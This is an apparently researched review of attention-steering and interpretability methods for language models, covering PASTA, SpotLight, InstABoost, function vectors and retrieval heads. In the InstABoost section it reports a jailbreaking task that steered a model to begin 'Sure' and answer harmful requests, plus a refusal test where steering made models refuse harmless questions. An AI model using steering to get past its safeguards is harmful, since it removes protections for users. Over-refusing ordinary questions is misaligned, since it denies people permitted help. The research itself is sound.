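$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1 + \psi_{\text{target}} - \psi_i}$$

The gap between the target and the final attention widens for high targets. A head that starts at 5 per cent with a target of 50 per cent ends at 34 per cent. Scaling the attention weights directly to match the target probably increases attention more than SpotLight does at the same nominal target. This may explain why the paper found that performance dropped sharply with direct scaling as the target rose, but held up with SpotLight.

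The comparison of SpotLight with PASTA covered seven instruction-tuned models, none newer than 2024, and its benchmarks included IFEval and HotpotQA. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three checkable instructions, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. The score is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction. Each HotpotQA question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with eight distracting ones, and the score is the share of questions answered exactly correctly.

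| Model | IFEval: unsteered | PASTA | SpotLight | HotpotQA: unsteered | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
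| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On IFEval, PASTA raised the average from 0.43 to only 0.44, while SpotLight raised it to 0.51. With ten instructions per prompt, the averages were 0.17 without steering, 0.18 with PASTA and 0.23 with SpotLight. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2 per cent without steering and 9.3 per cent with SpotLight. The HotpotQA gains are harder to interpret because the researchers emphasised the two supporting facts in each prompt, and a user who already knew which facts mattered could delete the other paragraphs instead.

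PASTA might have done better here with different settings. Venkateswaran and Contractor used 75 heads and an *α* of 0.01 in every model, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose the number of heads separately for each task. Seventy-five heads are 7 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.5 per cent of those in Llama 3.1 70B, where PASTA did not improve performance on IFEval.

Selecting heads also failed to prevent over-emphasis. In a test of refusals, a system prompt listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to questions about them. Some harmless questions contained alarming words, such as "blow up" in a question about becoming popular on social media. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. SpotLight raised correct refusals by 6.2 per cent on average and left harmless questions roughly unaffected at the 10 per cent target. At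 higher targets, it also made models refuse many harmless questions.

SpotLight makes generation slower. Llama 3.1 8B took 4.91 seconds per IFEval prompt instead of 3.70, and the method uses more memory because it prevents some of the usual caching.

### SpotLight on some heads only

Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried their method on subsets of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.1 8B. Steering one head in one layer, or all the heads in one layer, often gave lower IFEval scores than no steering. Steering every head in every layer worked best. They take this as a sign that information about the instructions is spread through the model.

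In another condition, they steered one head in each layer, always the one with the same number, and the model followed instructions better than it did without steering. Because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, this amounts to steering a more or less random set of 32 heads, 3 per cent of those in Llama 3.1 8B. This is the closest these studies come to testing random heads, and it suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on choosing the right ones. But they did not apply SpotLight's rule to heads chosen by performance, so the experiment can't show whether steering a good selection would beat steering every head.

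### InstABoost applies one multiplier everywhere

InstABoost is simpler still. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, a paper they revised in 2026, add the same constant *B* to the instruction's scores in every head and layer:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + B \quad \text{for } j \in S$$

This multiplies each instruction weight by *M* = *e<sup>B</sup>* before rescaling. They tested 15 tasks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning *M* between 1 and 20 for each. Some instructions told the model to answer with a given emotion or as if seeking power. The jailbreaking instruction told it to begin with "Sure," and answer even if the answer might be harmful. The table gives the average success rate for each type of task.

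| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (6 tasks) | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| AI persona (4) | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Jailbreaking (2) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Question answering (2) | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Reducing toxicity (1) | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

InstABoost had a clear lead only on jailbreaking. Adding a random vector to the model's internal state scored 0.825 on that task, so a high score doesn't require precise steering towards the instruction. On question answering and toxicity, no attention method did better than giving the instruction alone. The comparison also favours the newer methods, because Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the strength of SpotLight and InstABoost for each task but kept PASTA's *α* at 0.01. They selected PASTA's heads with a cut-off of *k* = 700,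 which keeps any head that ranks outside the worst third on every task.

The methods differed in their effect on fluency, which a second language model rated from 0 to 2 for each answer. Over the six emotions, fluency averaged 1.76 with the instruction alone, 1.81 with PASTA, 1.74 with InstABoost and 1.42 with SpotLight. For sadness, PASTA succeeded on 92 per cent of prompts with a fluency of 1.80, and InstABoost on 94 per cent with 1.48. PASTA, which steers only selected heads, thus achieved almost the same compliance with more fluent text, a point in favour of steering only part of the model.

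SpotLight's main problem at high targets was that its answers became less relevant to the question. When asked to define art while feeling sad, the model with a 40 per cent target described its sadness and never mentioned art. With InstABoost at *M* = 19, its answer was still about art. Across the sadness task, SpotLight's relevance fell steeply as its target rose, while InstABoost's declined only slightly.

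### The argument that selection is unnecessary

Guardieiro and colleagues support their method with Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that treats a transformer layer as a system of if-then rules. At each step, *m* rules from the instruction apply and compete with *k* rules from the rest of the prompt and the text so far. Without steering, each applicable rule gets the same attention. With a multiplier *M*, the instruction's rules together get a share of *mM*/(*mM* + *k*). For a competing rule to erase a fact or force in a false one, its strength has to grow by a factor of

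$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, 19 other rules and an *M* of 10, the factor is 29/20, or 1.45. With ten of each, it is 5.5. The protection weakens as the model writes, because each step adds to *k*. Boosting also weakens rules that the model should follow alongside the instruction, such as the details of the user's question. In the first example, their weight falls by the same factor, to 69 per cent of its original value, and with a large enough *M* they stop having any effect.

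They tested these predictions on a small model trained to apply such rules. Larger multipliers made the model harder to disrupt with hostile text. With *B* at 2.5, a multiplier of about 12, its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent.

They argue from this theory that selecting heads is unnecessary, because a head that gives the instruction almost no attention will still give it very little after a modest boost, so including it does no harm. The arithmetic is correct, but the theory describes a layer as a single distribution of attention over rules, without separate heads that do different jobs. It therefore can't rule out that some heads attend strongly to the instruction for reasons unrelated to following it, and a uniform boost would change those heads a great deal. Das found in Ultravox that attention to a span can be a poor guide to which heads are worth steering.

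### The same head under all three methods

Take a head that gives 5 per cent of its attention to the instruction and 95 per cent to everything else.

With *α* = 0.01, PASTA leaves the instruction's attention weight at 0.05 and reduces the remaining 0.95 to 0.0095. The total is then 0.0595, so the instruction receives 0.05/0.0595, or 84 per cent, of the attention.

With a 10 per cent target, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's attention weight of 0.05 by 0.10/0.05 = 2, which gives 0.10, and doesn't change the remaining 0.95. The weights now add up to 1.05, so the instruction gets 0.10/1.05, or 9.5 per cent, of the attention.

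A tenfold boost with InstABoost turns the 0.05 into 0.50. The total is 1.45, and the instruction gets about 34 per cent.

In each case the method multiplies the instruction's odds. These start at 1 to 19 and become 100 to 19 with PASTA, 2 to 19 with SpotLight and 10 to 19 with InstABoost. If a method multiplies the instruction's weights by *M*, a head that starts with share *p* ends with

$$p' = \frac{Mp}{Mp + 1 - p}$$

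*M* is 1/*α*, or 100, for PASTA and the chosen multiplier for InstABoost. For SpotLight, *M* is the target divided by *p*, so it differs for every head. The table applies the formula to heads with different starting shares.

| Share before steering | PASTA, *α* = 0.01 | SpotLight, 10% target | InstABoost, *M* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
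| 30% | 97.7% | 30.0% | 81.1% |

SpotLight finds the heads that attend weakly to the instruction and raises their attention to it to about the same level, leaving heads that already attend strongly unchanged. InstABoost mostly changes heads that already attend to the instruction somewhat. PASTA makes almost any head it modifies attend mainly to the instruction.

### Does strength explain the disagreement?

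Zhang and colleagues found that steering all heads hurts performance. The two later papers found that it helps, but they used weaker steering. At PASTA's usual setting, a head that starts with 5 per cent of its attention on the emphasised text keeps only 16 per cent for the rest of the prompt. If every head does this, the model gives very little attention to the biography in the JSON task, so a drop in performance is unsurprising. SpotLight leaves such a head with 90 per cent for the rest of the prompt, and a tenfold boost leaves it with 66 per cent. The results are compatible if steering all heads works at moderate strength and fails at high strength.

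This would also explain why heads must be selected for PASTA. Suppose that every head in a model with 1,024 heads starts with an attention share of 5 per cent. Steering 53 heads with PASTA would raise the average share across all heads to 9.1 per cent, and steering all of them with SpotLight would raise it to 9.5 per cent. Steering all of them with PASTA would raise it to 84 per cent. Choosing a few heads and steering gently may therefore be two ways to limit the overall increase in attention share. Zhang and colleagues found that PASTA's performance on its selected heads hardly changed with *α*. This fits the account because more than nine tenths of the heads in LLaMA-7B could still attend to the biography normally.

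SpotLight may also outperform PASTA because it raises total attention to the instruction more, but whether it does depends on how much attention the heads give the instruction before steering. If each head in Llama 3.1 8B starts at 5 per cent and PASTA steers 75 of them, the average across all heads would be 10.8 per cent with PASTA and 9.5 per cent with SpotLight. If each head starts at 1 per cent, the averages would be 4.6 per cent and 9.2 per cent. Measuring every head's starting share would show which case applies.

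Strength can't be the whole explanation, though. In the sadness example, SpotLight with a 40 per cent target lost the user's question and InstABoost with *M* = 19 did not. Yet for a head that starts with 5 per cent of its attention on the instruction, SpotLight raises the share to only 30 per cent, while InstABoost raises it to 50. SpotLight has a much larger effect on heads that barely attend to the instruction, raising a share of 0.1 per cent to 29 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for InstABoost. It therefore diverts heads that were attending to other parts of the prompt, probably including some that carried the question.

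It does seem to matter which heads are changed. InstABoost has no selection step, but its fixed multiplier acts mostly on heads that already attend to the instruction, so its success is weaker evidence against specialised heads than it first appears. PASTA's success is also weaker evidence for specialised heads, because a smaller adjustment across the whole model works at least as well on newer models.

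A fair test would keep the multiplier fixed and compare the selected heads, matched random heads and all heads. In the main comparisons with SpotLight and InstABoost, the multiplier and the set of heads changed together. The paper on V-Steer, a method for prompts with conflicting instructions, did compare selected heads with all heads.

### Attention steering in 2026 that still selects heads

Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, adapted PASTA to programs that someone has deliberately made hard to read, for example by renaming variables or adding useless code. Their method, CodeSteer, first analyses the program to find the parts that depend on the input and affect the output. It gives each token *j* a relevance *r<sub>j</sub>*, with most of the relevance on those parts, and then adjusts the attention weights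 while the model writes its answer:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,(r_j + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}{\sum_{l} A_{il}\,(r_l + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}$$

Here *β* sets the strength, and *ε* is a small constant that stops any token from losing all its weight. CodeSteer steers only some of the later layers, and about a quarter of the heads in each. Rong and colleagues chose the heads whose attention already best matched the relevant parts of the program, a form of attention mass. Choosing heads this way requires only a small set of example prompts and no head-by-head sweep. They wanted to shift the model's attention without disturbing heads that do other work, which is similar to the reason Zhang and colleagues gave.

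The models had to judge whether a stated result of a program was true or false. Qwen2.5-7B was right in 76.5 per cent of cases on one set of programs, 64.0 per cent after the programs were obfuscated, and 77.4 per cent with CodeSteer on the obfuscated programs. For DeepSeek-6.7B on another set, the figures were 79.0, 66.9 and 70.3. Across eight combinations of model and program set, CodeSteer recovered between 28 and 107 per cent of the accuracy lost to obfuscation. In most of them, pointing out the relevant code in the prompt recovered clearly less. CodeSteer did not help when the obfuscation changed a single expression, such as reversing the condition of a branch, because attending to the right lines does not ensure that the model evaluates them correctly.

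We don't know how much of this gain comes from selecting heads, because Rong and colleagues did not run CodeSteer on all heads or on random ones. Das's comparison of two sets of a hundred heads in Ultravox is better evidence that selection can matter, but it doesn't show whether the better set would beat moderately steering every head.

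## Do instructions and examples work through the same heads?

Attention steering starts from a written instruction, but a prompt can also set a task by example. Much of the best evidence that a few heads carry a task comes from prompts with examples, and it may not apply to written instructions if those work through different heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared instructions and examples in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, using function vectors, a method from Todd and colleagues. Only 4 to 7 of the 20 most important heads were the same for both.

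### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues asked whether a model that is given examples of a task forms an internal representation of the task, separate from any particular answer. For the task of naming a country's capital, a prompt might read "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France → Paris, Egypt →", and the model should continue with "Cairo".

They collected prompts like this that the model answered correctly and averaged each head's output at the last token. The countries vary from prompt to prompt while the task stays the same, so the average should lose most of what is specific to Egypt and keep what belongs to the task. Next they ranked the heads by their average indirect effect on prompts with shuffled answers and kept the highest-scoring ones. The average runs over many tasks, so the selected set of heads, *H*, is the same for all of them. The function vector for task *t*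 is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Finally, they gave the model only "Egypt →" and added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The remaining layers then ran as usual.

Suppose three selected heads have average outputs of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on capitals (the numbers are invented). Their sum, (3, 3), is the function vector for capitals. On antonyms the same heads average (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, 0), so the antonyms vector is (0, 3). If the residual stream at the end of "Egypt →" is (1, −1), adding the capitals vector changes it to (4, 2), and adding the antonyms vector instead changes it to (1, 2).

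The vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on such bare queries from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent across six tasks, and accuracy on capitals reached 83.2 per cent. These figures cover only queries that GPT-J gets right when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead, without selecting heads, raised average accuracy to only 9.5 per cent.

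Summing the heads' outputs and adding the total at one layer ignores the layer at which each head normally adds its output. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that adding each head's vector at its own layer works better, with an average score of 0.570, compared with 0.442 for adding the sum at one layer.

### What the vector contains

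The vectors contain more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector directly into token scores, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". To test whether the vector just makes capital cities more likely, they built a substitute that gave the same scores to the top 100 words. The substitute reached 58.1 per cent on capitals, compared with 83.2 for the original, and 4.8 per cent on antonyms, compared with 48.2. The original vectors also had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers use the vector together with "Egypt" to find "Cairo".

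Some vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the first item's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. GPT-J then answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it saw ten examples of the combined task. The same method was only 6 per cent accurate for translating the last item into French.

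The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, here "Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris". In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the heads combine these answers. They let the last token attend to only one example at a time, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt. On the capitals task, the weights depended mostly on position, and later examples had larger weights. When some examples fitted two different tasks, the heads attended more to the examples that fitted only one task.

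An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" contains no answers for these heads to attend to, so a model might need other heads to identify the task.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads also attend to earlier parts of the prompt, and Olsson and colleagues had proposed that these heads account for most of a model's use of context. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave each head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random text, and a function-vector score, which is its average indirect effect.

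They then took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. In seven models, no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The overlap is not very informative for the smallest models, since 2 per cent of 48 heads is a single head. The scores are also correlated. In most models, heads on one list ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

To see which heads matter for learning from examples, Yin and Steinhardt replaced between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads with their average outputs. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, but this effect depended on heads that scored high on both measures. When they left the top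 function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

Induction alone might not be enough for the capitals task. "Egypt" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so there is no repeated pattern to continue.

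The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for improving answers on prompts with ten examples, and the test prompts also had ten examples. They selected induction heads using random text. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because the prompt format stayed the same.

Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens of ordinary text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap between the two kinds of head shrank as models grew. Both findings can be right, because predicting the 500th token of a document is a different ability from working out a task from ten examples.

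The two kinds of head are also related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall as their attention patterns become more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance a lot. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a more direct test.

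### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions. They showed Llama 3.1 405B examples of each task and had it write about 200 short instructions and 200 longer ones. For each model and task, they kept the five that worked best. They used 50 tasks, nearly all from Todd and colleagues' collection, and concentrated on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in a base and a post-trained version.

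The difficulty was in scoring the heads. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the corrupted prompts needed some other text that doesn't convey the task. Davidson and colleagues tried three replacements, shown here for the instruction "Country to capital city correlation":

| Replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "ields Plug AD Allman" |
| Text from Wikipedia | "A major German defensive position" |
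| An instruction for another task | "Create a plural from this" |

Davidson and colleagues chose each random token to be about as probable, given the tokens before it, as the corresponding token in the real instruction. For the other two replacements, they matched the length and probability of the whole text. Without this matching, a head might score well just because it responds to shorter or less surprising prompts. The replacements still differ in that an instruction for another task indicates that there is a task to do. But the top heads barely changed with the type of replacement or the length of the instruction, so they averaged the scores and kept the top 20 heads for each model.

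In the best models, adding the resulting vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. With the actual instruction in the prompt, the post-trained 3B and 8B models reached 83 and 85 per cent, so the vector probably misses a good part of what the instruction contributes. The vector worked poorly in the base 8B model, partly because it was added a third of the way through the model, when the best layer was 15 of 32.

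Instruction vectors also did much worse than example vectors on prompts with ten shuffled examples. This setting is harder for instruction vectors because the shuffled pairs are misleading, and Davidson and colleagues had not selected the heads to overcome them.

### How many heads the two share

The table compares the top 20 heads for examples with the top 20 for instructions. The chance figures are for heads drawn at random from all heads in the model. The last column is the average indirect effect of the top example heads divided by that of the top instruction heads.

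| Model | Heads in model | Shared heads | Expected by chance | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 672 | 7 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 672 | 7 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The overlap is at least ten times what chance would give, but most of the heads differ. Some disagreement is normal for rankings of this kind. In *Attention Mean Fields*, two ways of ranking function-vector heads agreed on only five or six heads out of ten. But unreliable scores are unlikely to explain an overlap as low as 4 in 20, because the instruction heads stayed much the same when the wording and the replacement text changed.

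The top instruction heads have weaker effects than the top example heads, and the effects are spread over more heads. Among the top 100 heads, the median effect in the 3B models was almost the same for instructions and examples, and in the OLMo 2 models it was higher for instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models rely on a more diffuse set of heads to infer a task from an instruction than from examples. If so, a method that keeps only 20 heads will miss more of the process for instructions.

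The sizes of the effects are hard to compare directly, though. A shuffled prompt about capitals still lists ten capitals, which indicate what kind of answer to give, so one head may be enough to make the model produce the right city. A replaced instruction doesn't provide that information, which could explain some of the difference in strength.

*Causal Head Gating* provides separate evidence from a method that learns a gate for every head. The researchers fitted gates that made Llama 3.2 3B fail at five tasks with examples but still succeed with an instruction, then tested the gates on a sixth task. Accuracy with examples fell to zero on the sixth task. Accuracy with instructions held up well on three of the six tasks, including capitals. When they instead fitted gates to make the model fail with instructions and succeed with examples, accuracy with examples held up on four of the six tasks,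 but not on capitals. For plurals, these gates cut accuracy with an instruction from 98 per cent to zero, but accuracy with examples only from 98 to 92 per cent.

These results show that disabling one ability can leave the other largely intact, at least on some tasks. They don't show that the two are normally separate in the model, because the fitting procedure searched for gates that would separate them. The instruction prompts also included one example each, so they were not purely instructions.

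### Swapping heads and outputs

Because choosing the heads and averaging their outputs are separate steps, Davidson and colleagues could build vectors from the instruction heads' average outputs on example prompts, and from the example heads' average outputs on instruction prompts. Both kinds of vector did worse than the ordinary ones, but in most cases those built from the instruction heads lost less accuracy. The researchers infer that the instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples, while the example heads are less useful for instructions.

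They support this with the indirect effects of each set of heads on both kinds of prompt. The table shows how many percentage points patching one head adds, on average, to the probability of the right answer.

| Heads selected with | Tested on | 3B base | 3B post-trained | 8B base | 8B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Examples | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Instructions | Examples | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
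| Examples | Instructions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

In every model, the instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts than the example heads have on instruction prompts. However, the best heads for each kind of prompt also have larger effects on example prompts. The asymmetry reverses when each effect is measured relative to that of the heads selected for that kind of prompt. The instruction heads achieve 16 to 25 per cent of the example heads' effect on example prompts, while the example heads achieve 28 to 50 per cent of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. The accuracy result is better evidence for the original asymmetry, but the better mixture is also the one that uses example outputs, which may simply make stronger vectors.

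As a control, Davidson and colleagues built vectors from the heads with scores closest to zero, and these did no better than adding nothing. Vectors from the heads with the most negative scores often did worse than adding nothing. The choice of 20 heads therefore matters, but this is a weak control because heads with scores near zero are unlikely to help. Random heads from the same layers with outputs of similar size would have been a stricter control.

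The negative scores may come from heads that oppose the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the candidate heads in three Pythia models into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings tested, which covered two families of artificial rules. A head can be a writer on one task and a canceller on another, so averaging over tasks can hide a large effect.

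### Does adding both vectors help?

If examples and instructions produce different representations of a task, a model might benefit from having both. Davidson and colleagues added the two vectors and got higher accuracy than with either alone, except in the base 8B model. But adding two vectors makes a larger change to the residual stream, so they also tried adding the same vector twice. In some models and settings, this worked about as well as adding both kinds, and occasionally better.

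Part of the gain therefore comes from adding a larger vector. The advantage of using both vectors was clearer when Davidson and colleagues chose the best layers, and when they tested vectors on the kind of prompt the vectors were not extracted from. Doubling a vector doesn't control exactly for size, because two vectors of equal length at right angles add up to one about 1.4 times as long, while adding a vector to itself makes it twice as long. Scaling every combination to the same length would make the comparison fairer.

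*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that a function vector raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on an abstract pattern task from 1 to 86 per cent, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5 per cent. Length alone therefore can't explain why function vectors work in general, but this result doesn't show whether the instruction vector adds anything that a stronger example vector wouldn't.

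Different vectors can also have the same effect on behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour. So the difference between the vectors that examples and instructions yield is weak evidence that later layers treat them differently.

### What post-training changes

Instruction vectors work much better in post-trained models than in base models. To find out why, Davidson and colleagues took the vector from each post-trained model and added it to the base version. In Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B, this made the base model almost as accurate as the post-trained model with the same vector. In the smaller Llama 3.2 models, the vector had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

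In the three models where this worked, the base version could evidently already do the task once it was given the right vector. Post-training may mainly have changed how the model gets from the words of the instruction to that vector. It did not increase the number of heads shared between instructions and examples, or make the shared heads' outputs more alike. The instruction heads that were not shared were on average several layers deeper than the example heads in the base models, but at almost the same depth in the post-trained models.

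OLMo 2 is useful for this question because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation each made the instruction vectors more effective. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Example vectors worked in all four versions.

The model's accuracy with written instructions hardly changed over these stages, from 82 per cent in the base version to between 83 and 84 per cent in the other three. The base model could already follow instructions on these simple tasks, but the 20-head vector captured less of how it did so. A weak function vector therefore does not show that the model lacks the ability.

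### A representation that both kinds of prompt share

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method misses. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for one by converting each head's output into words and searching for heads whose top words describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 16 gives "cities" and "towns" for both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The second prompt doesn't contain the word "city", so the head can't simply be copying it.

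On average, 73 per cent of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and examples. They were largely different from the function-vector heads, which may be why the earlier method did not find them. Yang and colleagues then patched the heads' average outputs into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects and recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not produce the capital. When the patch worked, other heads that retrieve facts about Japan gave more weight to "Tokyo".

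The 73 per cent can't be compared directly with Davidson and colleagues' 4 to 7 heads in 20. Yang and colleagues counted a head if even one of its top ten words matched a list of task words on at least 10 per cent of prompts. Searching for the same words under both conditions makes the same heads more likely to qualify, whereas ranking heads by indirect effect doesn't require two heads to have similar outputs. The patching result is stronger evidence for a shared representation, because it shows that the outputs are partly interchangeable.

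The two studies are compatible if one set of heads identifies the task from an instruction, another identifies it from examples, and both pass it to some of the same later heads. This would also fit the results of *Causal Head Gating*, where disabling the model's ability to use one kind of prompt sometimes impaired its ability to use the other.

### What one-word tasks show about real instructions

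Nearly all of these tests score a short answer, and the head rankings depend only on its first token. If a vector makes a model continue "Egypt →" with "Cairo", the model has identified the task and retrieved a fact it learned in training. Many real instructions set several requirements that the model must meet throughout a response, such as writing a 300-word summary in a formal tone without names. One correct token is weak evidence that a model can do this.

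The selection of tasks also leaves out part of instruction following. Davidson and colleagues dropped several classification tasks because the instructions often failed to specify the expected form of the answer. PASTA's JSON test measured control over the form of an answer, so the heads Davidson and colleagues identified may not be the ones that matter for that test.

There is some evidence that these vectors affect longer text. When Todd and colleagues added the capitals vector to "When you think of Netherlands,", GPT-J continued "you think of Amsterdam" and went on to discuss other Dutch cities. But they added the vector at every new token, so this doesn't show that the model would keep to the task if the vector were added only once. Yang and colleagues strengthened the heads associated with Python while a model was writing JavaScript, and it switched to Python 90 per cent of the time.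 When they strengthened the heads further, it just repeated the word "Python".

The position where function vectors are extracted may also be a problem. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they tend to work only when extracted at the colon just before the answer, and a long response has no single position like that. These experiments also clearly separate the instruction ("Map a country to its capital city") from the input ("Egypt"), but real prompts often mix the two, as *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) points out.

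## Do a few heads govern how a model uses its context?

A model that has identified its task often still has to find the answer in the prompt, for example in a long report a user has pasted in. If the report contradicts what the model learned in training, the answer also depends on which source the model follows. Researchers have traced both finding the text and resolving the conflict to small sets of heads. The evidence is good for finding text, although only some of the heads involved are active at any one token. It is weaker for resolving conflicts, because a head that supports one answer in a short prompt can support the other in a longer one.

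### Heads that copy from the prompt

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy information out of long prompts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In one example, the needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

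By their definition, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle while the model is writing it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies:

$$R(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle, and *g<sub>h</sub>* is the set of tokens that head *h* copies. Suppose the needle has ten tokens and the model repeats them all. If the head attends most to "sandwich" when the model writes "sandwich", and does the same for "Dolores" and "Park" but not for the other seven tokens, it scores 0.3.

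Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They counted any head with a score above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In four base models (from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families) and seven variants, about 3 to 6 per cent of heads were retrieval heads, while between 45 and 73 per cent of heads never copied a token.

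The share of heads that qualify depends on the cut-off. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Patel, Trivedi and colleagues used the same score with a cut-off of 0.01 and counted every head that met the cut-off in at least one of five languages. They counted 18 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 21 per cent in Phi-3.5 and 26 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B.

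### What happens without these heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether models need the retrieval heads by masking them, a form of ablation. Masking the top 50, about 5 per cent of the heads, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads from outside the group lowered the scores much less.

The damage was gradual. With only the strongest heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. With more masked, the answer was made up, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Different heads therefore seem to carry different parts of the sentence, and the weaker ones can partly compensate for the loss of the stronger ones.

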